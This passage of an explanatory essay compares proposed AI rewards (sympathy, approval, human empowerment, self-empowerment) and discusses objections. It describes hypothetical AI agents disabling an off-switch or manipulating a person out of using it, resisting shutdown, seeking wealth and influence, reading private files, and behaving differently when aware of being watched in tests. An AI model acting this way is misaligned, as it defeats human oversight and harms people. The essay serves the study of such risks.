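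A powerful AI with sympathy alone might want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and so keep them all permanently drugged. Byrnes would therefore add approval, in the hope that the AI would take pride in being honest and respecting what people want. But he is not sure that pride would outweigh a strong wish for a particular outcome. He also worries that people behave well partly because they fear being caught, and that an AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no such fear. The AI might also sympathise with the wrong things, such as teddy bears, and spend its efforts on their welfare.

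All this is highly speculative. Byrnes has proposed how the brain might produce these rewards, but nobody has found the circuits, and he says his ideas badly need more scrutiny. He is also planning for a hypothetical AI that learns the way the human brain does, and he doesn't claim to know how to write a reward that would make it safe.

### Giving people more options

Cannell prefers a general drive, as he does in explaining why animals play. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he proposes that an AI should seek to empower people. The AI would not need a detailed account of human values, because whatever people want, they can usually get it more easily if they are healthy, wealthy and well informed. If a woman can reach four places in a room, she has log₂4 = 2 bits of empowerment. A helper that opens a door to twelve more places raises this to log₂16 = 4 bits without knowing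 where she wants to go.

Cannell describes an early test by Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which one simulated agent tried to increase another agent's options without knowing that agent's goal. The helper opened a door for the other agent and got out of its way, so it could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. But when the helper looked only a few steps ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because an agent in a narrow tunnel has few places to go.

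Taking the longer view is also a problem because people want to use up some of their options. Readers objected that the AI would steer people toward saving money and never spending it. Cannell suggested making the AI give the future less weight, or having it learn people's actual values for the near future and rely on empowerment for the distant future. Play can also involve giving up options. A child who makes a game of crossing the dining room without touching the floor deliberately rules out most of her routes, so a helper that tried to keep as many routes open as possible would have a reason to talk her out of the game.

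Byrnes's main objection, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, is that an AI can change what people want. Suppose someone wants to switch an AI off. The AI could disable the switch, which takes away an option, or persuade her not to use it. If it persuades her, she can still reach the switch, so a simple count of her options stays the same. Most people would say she has lost control if the AI manipulated her, but not if it gave her good advice.

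Byrnes doubts that anyone can define this difference precisely enough to build it into an AI. Even true information can change what a person wants, so a ban on influencing people's goals would rule out useful advice. He suspects that the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on thinking of a person's choices as having no earlier causes, and that an AI that understood those causes well would have little use for the idea. He also thinks Cannell assumes too readily that an AI would learn what it means to protect its own aims and then apply this to people. An AI with a fixed goal only has to keep that goal, whereas people are often still working out what they want.

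Cannell thinks an AI that sought human empowerment might plausibly want people to move their minds into computers and have fewer biological children. He accepts this, though many people would not. He sees it as a continuation of existing trends, and expects the values that differ most from empowerment to be the most likely to change anyway. But someone who wants children may not care whether that wish will last in the long run.

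### Seeking power for itself

An agent that sought its own empowerment would be more dangerous. Cannell says it would pursue knowledge, wealth, status and influence, and would not care about people. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, because an agent that is off can't influence anything and so has no empowerment.

Many AI safety researchers worry that almost any goal would lead a capable AI to seek power, because power is useful for most purposes. Thorstad challenges such arguments in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. His challenge is less reassuring about an agent rewarded for empowerment, because that agent would earn reward for gaining power whether or not the power was useful for anything else.

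How much power such an agent would seek depends on the time span its reward covers and the actions it can take. The agent with the four buttons measures its influence over the next lamp, and can get its full 2 bits by staying at the box permanently. An agent that measures its influence over the coming year, and can spend money or send messages, has far more to gain by acquiring resources. To limit this, designers would have to keep both the time span and the range of actions small, which would also limit what the agent could do for them.

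A reward for information carries a milder version of the same risk. The reward falls to zero once the agent has nothing left to learn, but outside a laboratory there is always more to learn, and the agent could gather some of that information by reading private files or provoking people to see how they react.

Cannell also points out that an agent seeking power for itself and one seeking it for people would behave alike at first, because both would begin by learning and gathering resources. He would try to tell them apart by examining how they work inside and by testing them in simulated worlds. The simulations would have to run long enough for the agents to diverge, and convincingly enough that a selfish agent did not realise someone was watching.
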